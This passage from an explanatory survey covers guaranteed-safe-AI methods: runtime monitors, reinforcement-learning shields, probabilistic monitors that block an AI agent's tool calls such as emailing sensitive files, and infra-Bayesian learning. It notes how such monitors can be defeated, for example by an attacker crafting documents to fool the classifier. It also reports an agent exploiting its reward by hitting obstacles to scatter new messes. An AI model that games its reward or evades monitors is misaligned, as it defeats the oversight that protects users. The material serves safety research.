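Platzer points out that renaming a verified file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" does not make any car safer, because the proof still applies only to a bouncing ball. A central dispute over "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that seeks safety proofs for powerful AI systems, is whether anyone can write models complete enough for such proofs to hold in the real world.

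### Checking the action and checking the world

ModelPlex, a tool Platzer developed with Stefan Mitsch, uses the verified model to produce two tests that the computer runs while the car is moving.

The *controller monitor* runs before each action. It takes the car's current state and the proposed action, and allows the action only if the verified controller could have chosen it in that state. If the car is moving at 20 m/s with 42 m left, the monitor rejects accelerating, which needs 42.8 m, and the car brakes instead.

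The model monitor runs after each action. According to the model, a car that brakes from 20 m/s for 0.1 seconds should slow to 19.5 m/s or less. On ice it would slow only to 19.7 m/s, so the check fails and the computer detects that the proof no longer applies to the car.

This warning may come too late. If the car first brakes with 40 m left, the model monitor detects the ice a tenth of a second later, when 38 m remain and the car needs nearly 65 m to stop. Driving at a steady speed beforehand would have given the monitor little evidence about the brakes.

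A failed check also doesn't always mean danger. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball modeled as losing no energy, and proves that the modeled ball never rises above its starting height. A real ball fails both monitors because it loses energy and each bounce is lower than the last, but it still never rises above its starting height.

Both monitors also depend on measurements, which contain errors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems that can observe only part of their state.

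### Learning inside a shield

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, which is dangerous if an error can cause a crash. A *shield* is a filter between the agent and the machine that checks each proposed action and replaces an unsafe one with a safe alternative. The safety proof covers every sequence of actions the shield permits, so it holds whatever the agent learns, and nobody has to verify the agent's neural network.

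At 20 m/s and 100 m from the obstacle, for example, the agent can brake or accelerate, and can learn which choice saves fuel or gives a smoother ride. Within 42.8 m, the shield makes it brake. This design uses the worst case only to rule out actions, and the agent maximises expected reward among the rest. A pure maximin agent would compare worst cases even when choosing between two safe actions.

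A shield with a single model either fails on ice or is too cautious on dry roads. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by giving the agent several candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. At every step, the agent may take only actions that all the remaining models permit. After each action, it uses the monitors to discard any model that the result contradicts.

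Suppose a car has one model for dry roads and one for ice. At 20 m/s it must at first have 70 m of room before it can accelerate. If it brakes while it still has plenty of room and its speed falls by 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, the evidence is against the ice model. Once the agent drops that model, it needs only 42.8 m. (For this test to work, the ice model has to claim that braking is at most 3 m/s², since a model that says only "at least 3" is consistent with dry roads too.)

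Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that favours actions likely to rule out models. If every wrong model can always be ruled out by some safe action, the probability that it remains under consideration tends to zero. If no safe action can distinguish two models, the agent has to keep choosing actions that are safe under both.

Their safety theorem assumes that one of the candidate models is accurate (the realizability assumption again) and that the same model stays accurate. If a car discards its ice model on a dry road, that model can't protect it when it reaches a frozen bridge. Fulton and Platzer partly address this by having the agent restore all its candidate models between subtasks, as when a car crosses a junction and then has to avoid a pedestrian. This works only if every state in which one subtask can end is a safe place to start the next.

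In Fulton and Platzer's main experiment, a simulated car had to follow another at a safe distance while an unknown factor distorted its acceleration. The factor stayed constant within each episode but changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while an earlier method that used one model had 204. The new method also earned more reward. The candidates included the factor's correct value, so the result supports the theorem in the case it covers. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proofs didn't extend to the code that ran.

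A shield also needs the positions of objects. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained an object detector on one picture of each dangerous object and one background. They fed the detector's output to the controller monitor, while the learning agent still saw the whole image. They compared this shielded agent with an unshielded one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO.

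| Simulated task | Unsafe actions, no shield | Unsafe actions, shield | Final reward, no shield | Final reward, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
| Clear up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, the reward encouraged the agent to hit obstacles, because doing so scattered new messes that it could earn points for collecting. The shield prevented this without changing the reward.

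The zeros follow from a theorem if the assumptions hold, so the experiment mainly tested the assumptions. One was that the detector's error would stay within a fixed margin, which is easier to achieve in simple graphics than on a street. Hunt and colleagues also left out the model monitor, so nothing would have warned the agent if its model of the physics had been wrong.

### Shields that loosen with measurement

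Feng and colleagues replaced the list of candidates with bounds that tighten as measurements come in. Suppose a designer knows only that a car's brakes deliver at least 3 m/s². The car can measure their strength, but each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². If the car accepts a one-in-a-million chance that its bound is wrong, the average of $n$ measurements guarantees a braking rate of

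$$\text{average} - \frac{4.75 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the measurements average 5 m/s², one measurement guarantees only 2.6 m/s², which is worse than the 3 m/s² the designer already knew. Twenty-five measurements guarantee about 4.5 m/s² and reduce the stopping distance from 66.7 m to 44.2 m. A hundred measurements reduce it to 42 m.

The agent has a fixed budget for the total probability of error and can learn how to allocate it. It must choose which measurements to use without looking at the measured values, because otherwise it could pick the ones that make a dangerous action look safe. For the same reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

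The framework can also handle conditions that vary from place to place. If a train track's slope is unknown but there is a known limit on how quickly it can change, a measurement at one point limits how steep the track can be nearby, with a margin that grows with distance. The guarantee is no longer absolute, but it requires a probability distribution only for the measurement errors, not for the slopes.

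*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to enlarge the set of states in which the shield lets the agent operate. It proposes a larger set from one batch of data and certifies it with another, because a set chosen to fit the first batch would tend to look safer on that batch than it is.

Shields are still uncommon in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of software connecting verification tools to standard learning programs. It provides a Python library to connect them, but the designer still has to supply a model of the environment.

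### Bounding the risk when facts are uncertain

The car's shield can measure speed to within a small error. An AI agent that handles office documents depends on vaguer facts, such as whether a file contains confidential data. The agent is a language model that calls software tools, for example to copy a file or send an email. A monitor can pause each call, work out its effect, and block it if that effect would break a policy.

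Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, write such policies in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules. One rule might be that a copy of a sensitive file is sensitive. The monitor may have only a classifier's estimate of the probability that the original is sensitive, and the simplest way to use this estimate is to round it to yes or no.

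Rounding each probability to yes or no can hide a risk that accumulates across messages. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of referring to confidential business and another a 25% chance. With a cut-off of 50%, the monitor treats both as harmless. The chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes private data from file A, combines the result with file B, copies the combined file and emails the copy to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance. The tool that removes private data fails 10% of the time. The email leaks sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool fails.

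If the three facts are independent, the chance that A leaks is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is

$$0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272.$$

But the tool may fail precisely on the kind of data that A contains. The chance that A leaks could then be as high as the tool's whole failure rate, 0.1. If the tool never fails when B is sensitive, the two risks add up to 0.3. A policy that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block the email under this second calculation but not under the first.

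The gap can be much larger. If the agent runs the tool twice on the same file, assuming that the runs fail independently cuts the estimated failure rate from 10% to 1%. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true rate may still be 10%.

The method therefore takes the worst case over the credal set, which is the set of all joint distributions that match the stated probabilities and obey the rules. If the monitor has only a range for a probability, the set covers every value in that range. An engineer can get such a range by testing a tool. For example, no failures in 300 trials gives an upper limit of about 1% on the tool's failure rate, at 95% confidence. Knowing that two facts are independent or positively correlated can shrink the set.

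The exact worst case is the solution to a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. The program needs a separate variable for every combination of true and false facts, so 30 facts require over a billion variables. Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this by tracking only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that both facts in each pair are true, which for 30 facts means 30 single probabilities and 435 pair probabilities.

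Pairs are enough to express the rules because any Datalog record of an agent's actions can take a form in which each derived fact depends on at most two others. The probability of "$x$ or $y$" is then

$$P(x)+P(y)-P(x\text{ and }y).$$

The pair probabilities must also form a positive semidefinite matrix. Every genuine distribution meets this condition, but so do some impossible sets of numbers. The maximum over all the sets that meet it can be higher than the true worst case but never lower, so the monitor may block an action unnecessarily but won't allow one that the exact calculation would block. The relaxed problem is a *semidefinite program*, which standard software can solve in time polynomial in the number of facts.

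The tests used 197 sequences of terminal commands from the Intercode-NL2Bash benchmark and 377 sequences of tool calls from ATBench. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compared their method with three others. Praline also computes worst-case bounds but uses slower solvers. The Monte Carlo method draws random samples as if the facts were independent. The deterministic method rounds each probability to yes or no. "Security" below is the share of actions the monitor should have blocked that it did block, and "utility" is the share of its blocks that were correct. The ranges cover risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%.

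| Method | Intercode security | Intercode utility | ATBench security | ATBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.3–100% |
| Praline | 100% | 97.1–97.9% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| Monte Carlo | 60.0–70.2% | 100% | 78.7–91.9% | 100% |
| Deterministic | 70.2–93.9% | 96.9–100% | 83.5–96.5% | 94.9–100% |

The new method averaged 0.2 seconds per task on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, while Praline averaged 1.0 and 7.2. On six further tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, both methods scored 100%, but the new one was slower, taking 1.9 seconds to Praline's 0.3.

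These scores measure agreement with the exact worst-case calculation, not real leaks. An action counted as one that should be blocked if its exact worst-case risk was over the limit, so any method with a valid upper bound on that risk is guaranteed to score 100% on security. The probabilities for the two agent benchmarks were random numbers, and tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules were left out because the exact calculation was too slow. The experiment does show that the approximation is quick to compute and stays close to the exact worst case on small problems.

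The comparison also exaggerates the harm from assuming independence. In the main test, the Monte Carlo method picked a random value from each probability range, while the worst-case methods could use the highest. When the Monte Carlo method also used the highest values, in a second test on Intercode, its security rose to between 83.0% and 95.8%. The second test showed that assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. When the sensitive files tended to occur together, the chance that at least one was present was lower than independence implies. At a risk limit of 20%, the Monte Carlo method's utility fell to 60.6%, compared with 98.2% for the semidefinite program.

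Long tasks are harder for the worst-case method. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk that at least one is sensitive is 100%, because it's possible that no two are ever sensitive at once. If the files are independent, the risk is 64%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can approach 100% on long runs, and then the monitor blocks everything unless someone supplies more information about the correlations.

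The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't change how often the tools fail. Someone who writes a document to fool the classifier breaks this assumption, and the true risk may then exceed the computed limit. Even without an attacker, the monitor needs a rule for what each command does to sensitive data, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can model in advance.

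## How can a worst-case agent learn from experience?

If nobody can model a system in advance, the agent has to learn about it from experience. A worst-case agent can learn *partial laws*, which limit what can happen without fully determining it, so it doesn't need to learn exactly how the world works. The rule that a drawbridge is never raised when the light is green is a partial law, because it doesn't specify how the bridge behaves at other times. The agent relies on the law and assumes the worst about whatever the law leaves open.

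### A robot that sometimes fails to move

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a robot that has to pass through three points in a row. Each attempt to reach the next point succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, which may differ from one attempt to the next. A failed attempt leaves the robot where it was.

If the chance of success were always $p$, the expected number of tries $N$ for one step would be one try plus, with probability $1-p$, a fresh start:

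$$N = 1 + (1-p)N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = \frac1p.$$

This gives 1.11 tries at best and 1.67 at worst. The worst case stays 1.67 even if the probability changes between attempts, because lowering it on any attempt can only add tries. The chance that the robot completes both steps in exactly two tries is between 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.9² = 0.81.

This is a small *robust Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it, consists of states, actions, rewards, a starting distribution and a probability for each possible next state after each action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from what the agent has seen so far. The robust version replaces the exact transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $U$ and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

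$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Like Wald, Grand-Clément treats the problem as a game against nature.

Liell-Cock and Staton also imagine the three points as the near side, middle and far side of a road. Ending on the near side scores 0, in the middle −10, and on the far side 10. Suppose the robot has time for two moves and there is no discounting. Solving the problem starts with the last move.

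| Position with one move left | Score if it stays | Worst expected score if it moves | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 | Move |
| Near side | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 | Stay |

The first move therefore leads to a position worth 2 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its worst expected value is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. That is better than never setting off, which scores 0. A robot that made both moves whether or not the first succeeded would have a worst expected score of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 9 = −2.4, so it would do better not to set off. The worst-case probability of moving also depends on the robot's position, being low in the middle of the road and high on the near side with one move left.

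Working backwards like this requires that nature's choice in one state not restrict its choices in other states, a condition called rectangularity. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that, in general, only rectangular uncertainty sets allow it.

A range like 0.6 to 0.9 can come from leaving something out of the model. Suppose a move succeeds 90% of the time on a dry floor and 60% of the time on a wet one, and cleaners wet the floor on their own schedule. An exact model would have to include the cleaners. A coarser model ignores the floor and keeps only the range, and its guarantee of at most 1.67 tries on average holds for any cleaning schedule. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, describes the general method, in which the designer merges detailed states into coarser ones, replaces exact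 probabilities with credal sets, and keeps a performance guarantee for the detailed process.

So far the robot has used its range without learning it from experience. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most research on learning in robust Markov decision processes assumes an uncertainty set of a fixed shape, centred on a simulator in which the agent trains. An agent without an accurate simulator must learn from the real world which constraints hold.

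### A prior over partial laws

Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel developed, lets an agent do this. Each hypothesis is a partial law in the form of a credal set. More exactly, hypothesis $i$ gives a set $C_i(\pi)$ of distributions over everything the agent might see if it follows policy $\pi$. Because the set depends on the policy, it can describe a world that reacts to the agent's plans, as Omega did. A prior gives each hypothesis a weight $w_i$, and the agent chooses

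$$\max_\pi\ \sum_i w_i \min_{P\in C_i(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_P[u],$$

where $u$ is the total value of what happens. The minimum is inside the sum, so the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and an ordinary average across hypotheses. If every set contains one distribution, this is a standard Bayesian agent. If there is only one hypothesis, it is a maximin agent.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed a small agent of this kind. They contrast this weighted mixture with a "Knightian" one, which pools all the sets and takes a single worst case. Suppose the delivery robot gives a weight of 0.8 to the law that the chance of a raised bridge is between 0.02 and 0.15, and 0.2 to the law that it is between 0.02 and 0.4. As before, the worst expected crossing times are 17.5 and 30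 minutes, and the road takes 25. The weighted mixture gives 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 30 = 20 minutes, so the robot crosses the bridge. The Knightian mixture gives 30 minutes, so it takes the road.

Choosing a prior is still difficult, because the decision depends on the weights. The robot crosses only if it gives the narrower law a weight above 0.4. But the agent only has to judge how plausible each law is, without putting a probability on everything the laws leave open.

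Kosoy uses the risk of a stroke to explain why this differs from assuming the worst about everything. An agent that assumed the worst about everything would have to plan for a stroke in the next few seconds. In her account, an infra-Bayesian agent is pessimistic only about things it cannot know. It can learn a law that puts an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and then plan accordingly.

She also offers an informal analogy with logic. A theory is a set of axioms, and a model of it is any world in which they are all true. In standard logic, a statement is provable exactly when it is true in every model. An agent that assumes the worst model of its theory therefore counts on a gain only if it can prove it will get it, and it makes every gain it can prove. The analogy is loosest about the source of the axioms, because a logician is given them, while the agent has to learn them and may give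 weight to false ones.

Partial laws also weaken the realizability assumption. Kosoy argues that a Bayesian agent with limited computing power has to assume that the whole universe is simple and easy to compute, which is false. An infra-Bayesian agent only has to assume that the universe has some simple, easy-to-compute regularities that it can use.

### Betting on half the bits

Suppose an agent watches a stream of 100 bits. Before each one, it may bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet wins 0.9 and a wrong one loses 1. The odd-numbered bits follow one of four rules, and the agent gives more weight to the two simplest. The rules don't limit the even-numbered bits, so those may depend on the agent's past bets.

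| Law for the odd-numbered bits | Prior weight | Weight after bit 1 is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Always 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Alternate, starting with 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

On bit 1, the laws that predict 0 and those that predict 1 have equal weight. Either bet is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, so the agent passes. Suppose bit 1 is 0. On bit 3, a bet on 0 is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.52, so the agent takes it. By bit 5 only one law is left, and the agent wins every odd-numbered bet from then on.

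The agent passes on every even-numbered bit because a bet on either 0 or 1 loses 1 in the worst case, and tossing a coin to decide has an expected payoff of −0.05 whatever the bit is. The agent's total is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1 if the odd bits are always 0, and 48 × 0.9 − 1 = 42.2 if they alternate. An agent that knew the law from the start could guarantee 45.

A Bayesian agent that used Laplace's rule for the even bits would bet whenever it gave one side a probability above about 0.53. If these bits alternated between 0 and 1, it would lose eight bets before its forecasts came close enough to one half for it to stop. If instead nine in ten of the even bits were 0, the Laplace agent would soon be earning about 0.7 on each, while the agent with the four laws would keep passing.

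Adding stronger laws to the list can keep the agent from missing an easy profit like this. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.1 to a law under which every even bit is 1. It could bet on 1 until it lost once and then pass for good. If the stronger law is true, this plan wins 50 × 0.9 = 45. If only the weaker laws are true, the plan loses at most 1, because a single loss refutes the stronger law. The prior-weighted value is 0.1 × 45 − 0.9 × 1 = 3.6, so the agent tries it. With only eight even bits left, the same calculation gives 0.72 − 0.9 = −0.18, and the agent would pass. The agent therefore risks a small loss on an unlikely law when enough bets remain for the possible gains to outweigh it.

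In this game, the agent learns mostly by ruling out laws that the data contradict. The full infra-Bayesian update rule also accounts for the value at stake in events that didn't happen, so that the agent keeps following its original plan.

### Which benchmark should the learner match?

Appel and Kosoy study how fast an agent can learn when its models are partial. They call such models "robust" or "multivalued", though Kosoy announced the paper as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". In each round the agent picks an action $a$, sees an observation $o$ and collects a reward $r(a,o)$. A model $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action. Nature may pick any distribution in that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. A model is true if nature always picks from the model's sets. Several models can be true at once, such as "at least half the moves succeed"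 and "at least 60% of the moves succeed".

The value that model $M$ guarantees for action $a$, written $f^M(a)$, is the lower expectation of the reward under $M(a)$. Over $T$ rounds, the agent's regret against a true model $M$ is

$$T\max_a f^M(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\Big],$$

taken for the behaviour of nature that makes it largest. The benchmark is an agent that knows the law but not what nature will do within it. In the bit game, this benchmark earns 45. Since the learner needs low regret against every true model, it has to do about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. It can also earn more than the guarantee if nature is kinder than the law requires.

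Researchers who study adversarial learning usually compare the learner with the best single action in hindsight. That benchmark is too demanding here, because an "action" can be a whole policy for an episode of many steps. For example, a robot might face a door with a keypad. In each episode, it presses 0 or 1 twenty times, and the door then opens or stays shut. The robot's model has two states, open and shut, and lets nature choose whether the last press opens the door. Nature can therefore fix a secret code that never changes. The best policy in hindsight enters this code and succeeds in every episode. A learner has 2²⁰, or about a million, codes to try and needs more than 500,000 episodes on average before the door first opens. Each extra press doubles the number of codes. Appel and Kosoy cite a proof that for some robust decision processes, regret against the best action must grow exponentially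 with the length of the episode.

The maximin benchmark avoids this problem because the robot's model also allows the door to stay shut whatever the code. The guaranteed value is 0, so the robot has no regret. Learning becomes possible partly because this standard is lower. A robot that never opened the door would meet it perfectly, even though a working code existed. A low-regret guarantee is more useful when the true laws on the agent's list guarantee a higher value.

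### How fast can it learn?

For robust Markov decision processes with short episodes and a manageable number of states, Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has a regret of at most

$$\tilde O\big(H\sqrt{S^3AT}\big).$$

$H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. The $\tilde O$ notation omits constant and logarithmic factors. The result assumes, roughly, that nature can always hold the agent's expected total reward for an episode to 1 or less.

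Regret grows with $\sqrt T$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. With 10 steps, 5 states and 4 actions, the formula gives a regret of about $224\sqrt T$. Ignoring the hidden factors, the average falls to 0.1 per episode after 5 million episodes, and halving it takes four times as many. Doubling the number of states multiplies the regret by 2.8.

The best earlier bound was $\tilde O(H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2})$, where one factor of $H$ comes from a different scale for rewards. After adjusting for that, the new bound is lower once $T$ exceeds about $S^7A$, which is 312,500 episodes in this example. Cutting the average regret to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one.

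Part of the algorithm forecasts what nature will do by simulating a prediction market. In the general version, which handles a finite list of models, each model has a bettor that bets against the market's odds when they fall outside the set the model allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept falling outside the set a true model allows, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 models and an accepted failure probability of 1%, the total forecasting error against a true model is at most $\ln(2\times1000/0.01)\approx12.2$ over any number of rounds, on a scale where one round's error can be at most 1.

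A forecast can agree with a true model and still be too high. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a model that guarantees a reward of at least 0.7. If the real reward is always 0.8 and the forecast is always 0.9, both are consistent with the model. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever rewards are lower than forecast. The rest of the algorithm uses the forecasts to pick actions that either earn close to what the plausible models guarantee or help tell those models apart.

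The algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Its regret bound depends on the number of episodes and doesn't limit computing time. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in these decision processes.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler case. In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly chooses from the same options, and its choices have no lasting effect on its environment. In the paper's version, options and outcomes are lists of numbers, rewards are linear, and a law is a set of linear equations connecting the chosen option to the average outcome. For example, a law might fix the average total sales of two shops for each advertising budget, but not how the sales divide between them.

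A simple version of the method repeats the same option for a block of $n$ rounds and averages the outcomes, which reduces the random error to about $1/\sqrt n$. The learner keeps a set of average outcomes it considers possible, chooses the option with the best worst case over that set, and enlarges the set if a block's average falls outside it. The set starts too small, which makes the learner optimistic at first, but each enlargement corrects this, and the number of enlargements grows only with $\log n$. Over $T$ rounds, the total regret is about $n+T/\sqrt n$, which is smallest when $n$ is near $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the best block length is about 10,000 and the regret is about 20,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

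Their main algorithm improves this to $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$, or about 1,000 on the same rough scale, and runs in polynomial time. No algorithm can do much better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order $\sqrt T$. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small extensions of the problem are NP-hard, so they are very unlikely to have efficient algorithms. Partial laws reduce what an agent has to know, but finding the best action under them can still take too much computation.

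### Learning what is possible

A learner can also learn a logical model without using probabilities. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that lists the possible outcomes in each situation before seeing what happens. In one example, the learner can learn a car's physics but not its driver's behavior. From a standstill, the car may stay put or pull away, but its acceleration is limited.

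If $x$ is the situation, $h^*(x)$ the set of outcomes the true law allows, $\alpha$ the learner's list and $y$ the actual outcome, the list is correct when

$$y\in\alpha\subseteq h^*(x).$$

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake when its list of possible outcomes leaves out the actual one, and an underconfidence mistake when the list includes an outcome the law rules out. It discovers overconfidence mistakes at once, but it may never discover underconfidence mistakes, because an impossible outcome doesn't happen.

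Suppose a robot visits doors in a very large building. One door is always open, but the robot doesn't know which. Any other door may be open or locked on any visit. Over 10,000 visits, the robot could list both outcomes for a door until it has found that door open 100 times and never locked, and from then on list only "open". It makes an underconfidence mistake when it lists both outcomes for the always-open door, which happens at most 100 times. It makes an overconfidence mistake when it lists only "open" and the door is locked. This requires a door that was open on 100 earlier visits, so there can be fewer than 100 such doors, and each causes only one mistake. The robot therefore makes fewer than 200 mistakes in total, or $2\sqrt N$ for $N$ visits. Kosoy's theorems show that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than $\sqrt N$ mistakes here, which is 100 for 10,000 visits.

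Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the best learner's number of mistakes follows one of only three patterns. Depending on the list of hypotheses, it is bounded, about $\sqrt N$, or proportional to $N$. For a finite list, it is always bounded by the number of hypotheses minus one. In classical online learning, only the bounded and proportional rates occur. These results assume that the true law is on the list. Kosoy's early attempts to remove that assumption suggested that the classical methods don't carry over.

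In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) consider lists of hypotheses that omit the true law, in a related problem where the learner must name one acceptable answer. The regret it can achieve depends on the feedback it gets. If it sees only one acceptable answer, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds $T$, even with just three hypotheses. If it also learns whether its own answer was acceptable, regret grows roughly with $\sqrt T$. If it sees all the acceptable answers, regret stays bounded for some classes of hypotheses.

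*Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) considers learning with a list of hypotheses that can grow over time. The full list may be infinite, as long as only finitely many hypotheses restrict the situations available by a given time.

### Writing laws as sentences

An agent with a prior over laws needs a way to write the laws down and decide which ones are simple. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops a proposal by Kosoy in which each hypothesis is a set of sentences in a formal language. Shorter descriptions get more weight, as in AIXI, and each extra bit could, for example, halve the weight. The agent would be similar to AIXI, but its hypotheses would be partial laws instead of complete programs for the world.

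In this language, "and" means the overlap of two sets of distributions, so the law "the chance of rain is at least 0.2 and at most 0.6" allows every value from 0.2 to 0.6. "Or" combines two sets and adds every mixture of their members, so "the chance of rain is 0.2 or 0.6" allows the same range.

This "or" breaks the rule of ordinary logic that "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Suppose we add "and the chance is 0.4" to "the chance is 0.2 or 0.6". The combined law is consistent, because 0.4 is between 0.2 and 0.6. But if we add the condition to each half first, we get "0.2 and 0.4" or "0.6 and 0.4", and no distribution satisfies either half.

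Sentences can also describe how a system changes over time. Suppose an action moves a robot from either of two rooms to the other with probability at least 0.9, and the robot can't see which room it is in. The chance that it is in the intended room is at least 0.9 after one move, 0.81 after two, and about 0.73 after three. Without observations, the range of possible beliefs keeps widening.

A first-order version of the language works for finite sets and covers the examples in *Infra-Bayesian Logic*. A higher-order version would also allow sentences about predicates, meaning statements about other statements, but it has no working *semantics*, the rules that assign each sentence a mathematical meaning. One obstacle is that the natural choice of semantics requires "and" to be continuous, so that a small change in either of the sentences it joins makes only a small change in the meaning of the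 whole. The sentence "the robot is exactly at the 0-metre mark and exactly at the $d$-metre mark" is a contradiction for any $d$ above zero, however small, but can be true at $d=0$. A finite set of positions avoids this jump because the marks can't come arbitrarily close together.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* tries several other semantics for the higher-order version, but none of them works. It is unclear whether the problem is technical or deeper. However, an infra-Bayesian version of AIXI could work without the logic. Each hypothesis could instead be a program that consults an *oracle*, a source of answers from outside the program. The credal set would then contain the environments that the program produces with each possible oracle, together with their mixtures, and the program's length would determine the hypothesis's weight.

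## Can pessimism be limited to what the data leave plausible?

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case within each partial law and averages across the laws. A more conventional way to limit pessimism is for the agent to keep a list of complete probabilistic models, update their probabilities by Bayes' rule, and take the worst case only over the models that remain plausible given the data.

### The worst of the leading models

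Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent of this kind. It ranks its models by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data so far, and takes them from the top until their total exceeds a fixed share $\beta$. If $M_\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in M_\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

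where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose the agent has three models and must choose between a risky action and a safe one.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst, β = 0.90 | Worst, β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | | | |
| Risky action | 10 | 8 | −100 | 4 | 8 | −100 |
| Safe action | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

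The average slightly favours the risky action. With $\beta=0.90$, models 1 and 2 are enough because their probabilities total 0.95, so the agent ignores model 3 and takes the risky action. With $\beta=0.99$, it needs all three models and chooses the safe action.

Limiting pessimism with a cut-off can make an agent bolder than one that averages over the models, because a model below the cut-off has no influence, however bad the outcome it predicts. If the risky action's value under model 3 were −200, the average would be −1 and an expected-utility agent would choose the safe action, but the agent with $\beta=0.90$ would still choose the risky one.

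The choice also depends on how finely the designer divides the models. Suppose the designer splits model 2 into ten variants with a probability of 0.025 each, all of which value the risky action at 8. Model 3 is now the second most probable, so it belongs to the set even at $\beta=0.90$, and the agent chooses the safe action even though the average is still 4. The uniform distribution had a similar weakness when the designer of the delivery robot split "down" into three kinds of weather.

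A pessimistic agent rarely explores, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and uses them to calculate what the mentor would earn. The agent lets the mentor act if that amount exceeds the agent's own guaranteed value by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor act if its guaranteed value is zero, the lowest possible value, since rewards range from 0 to 1.

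In the example, suppose the agent with $\beta=0.99$ believes that the mentor would take the risky action. On 95% of draws the agent picks model 1 or 2, where the mentor would earn 10 or 8, compared with the agent's guaranteed 3, so it will probably ask the mentor. If the mentor takes the risky action and no disaster follows, model 3 loses probability, and the agent may later take the same action itself.

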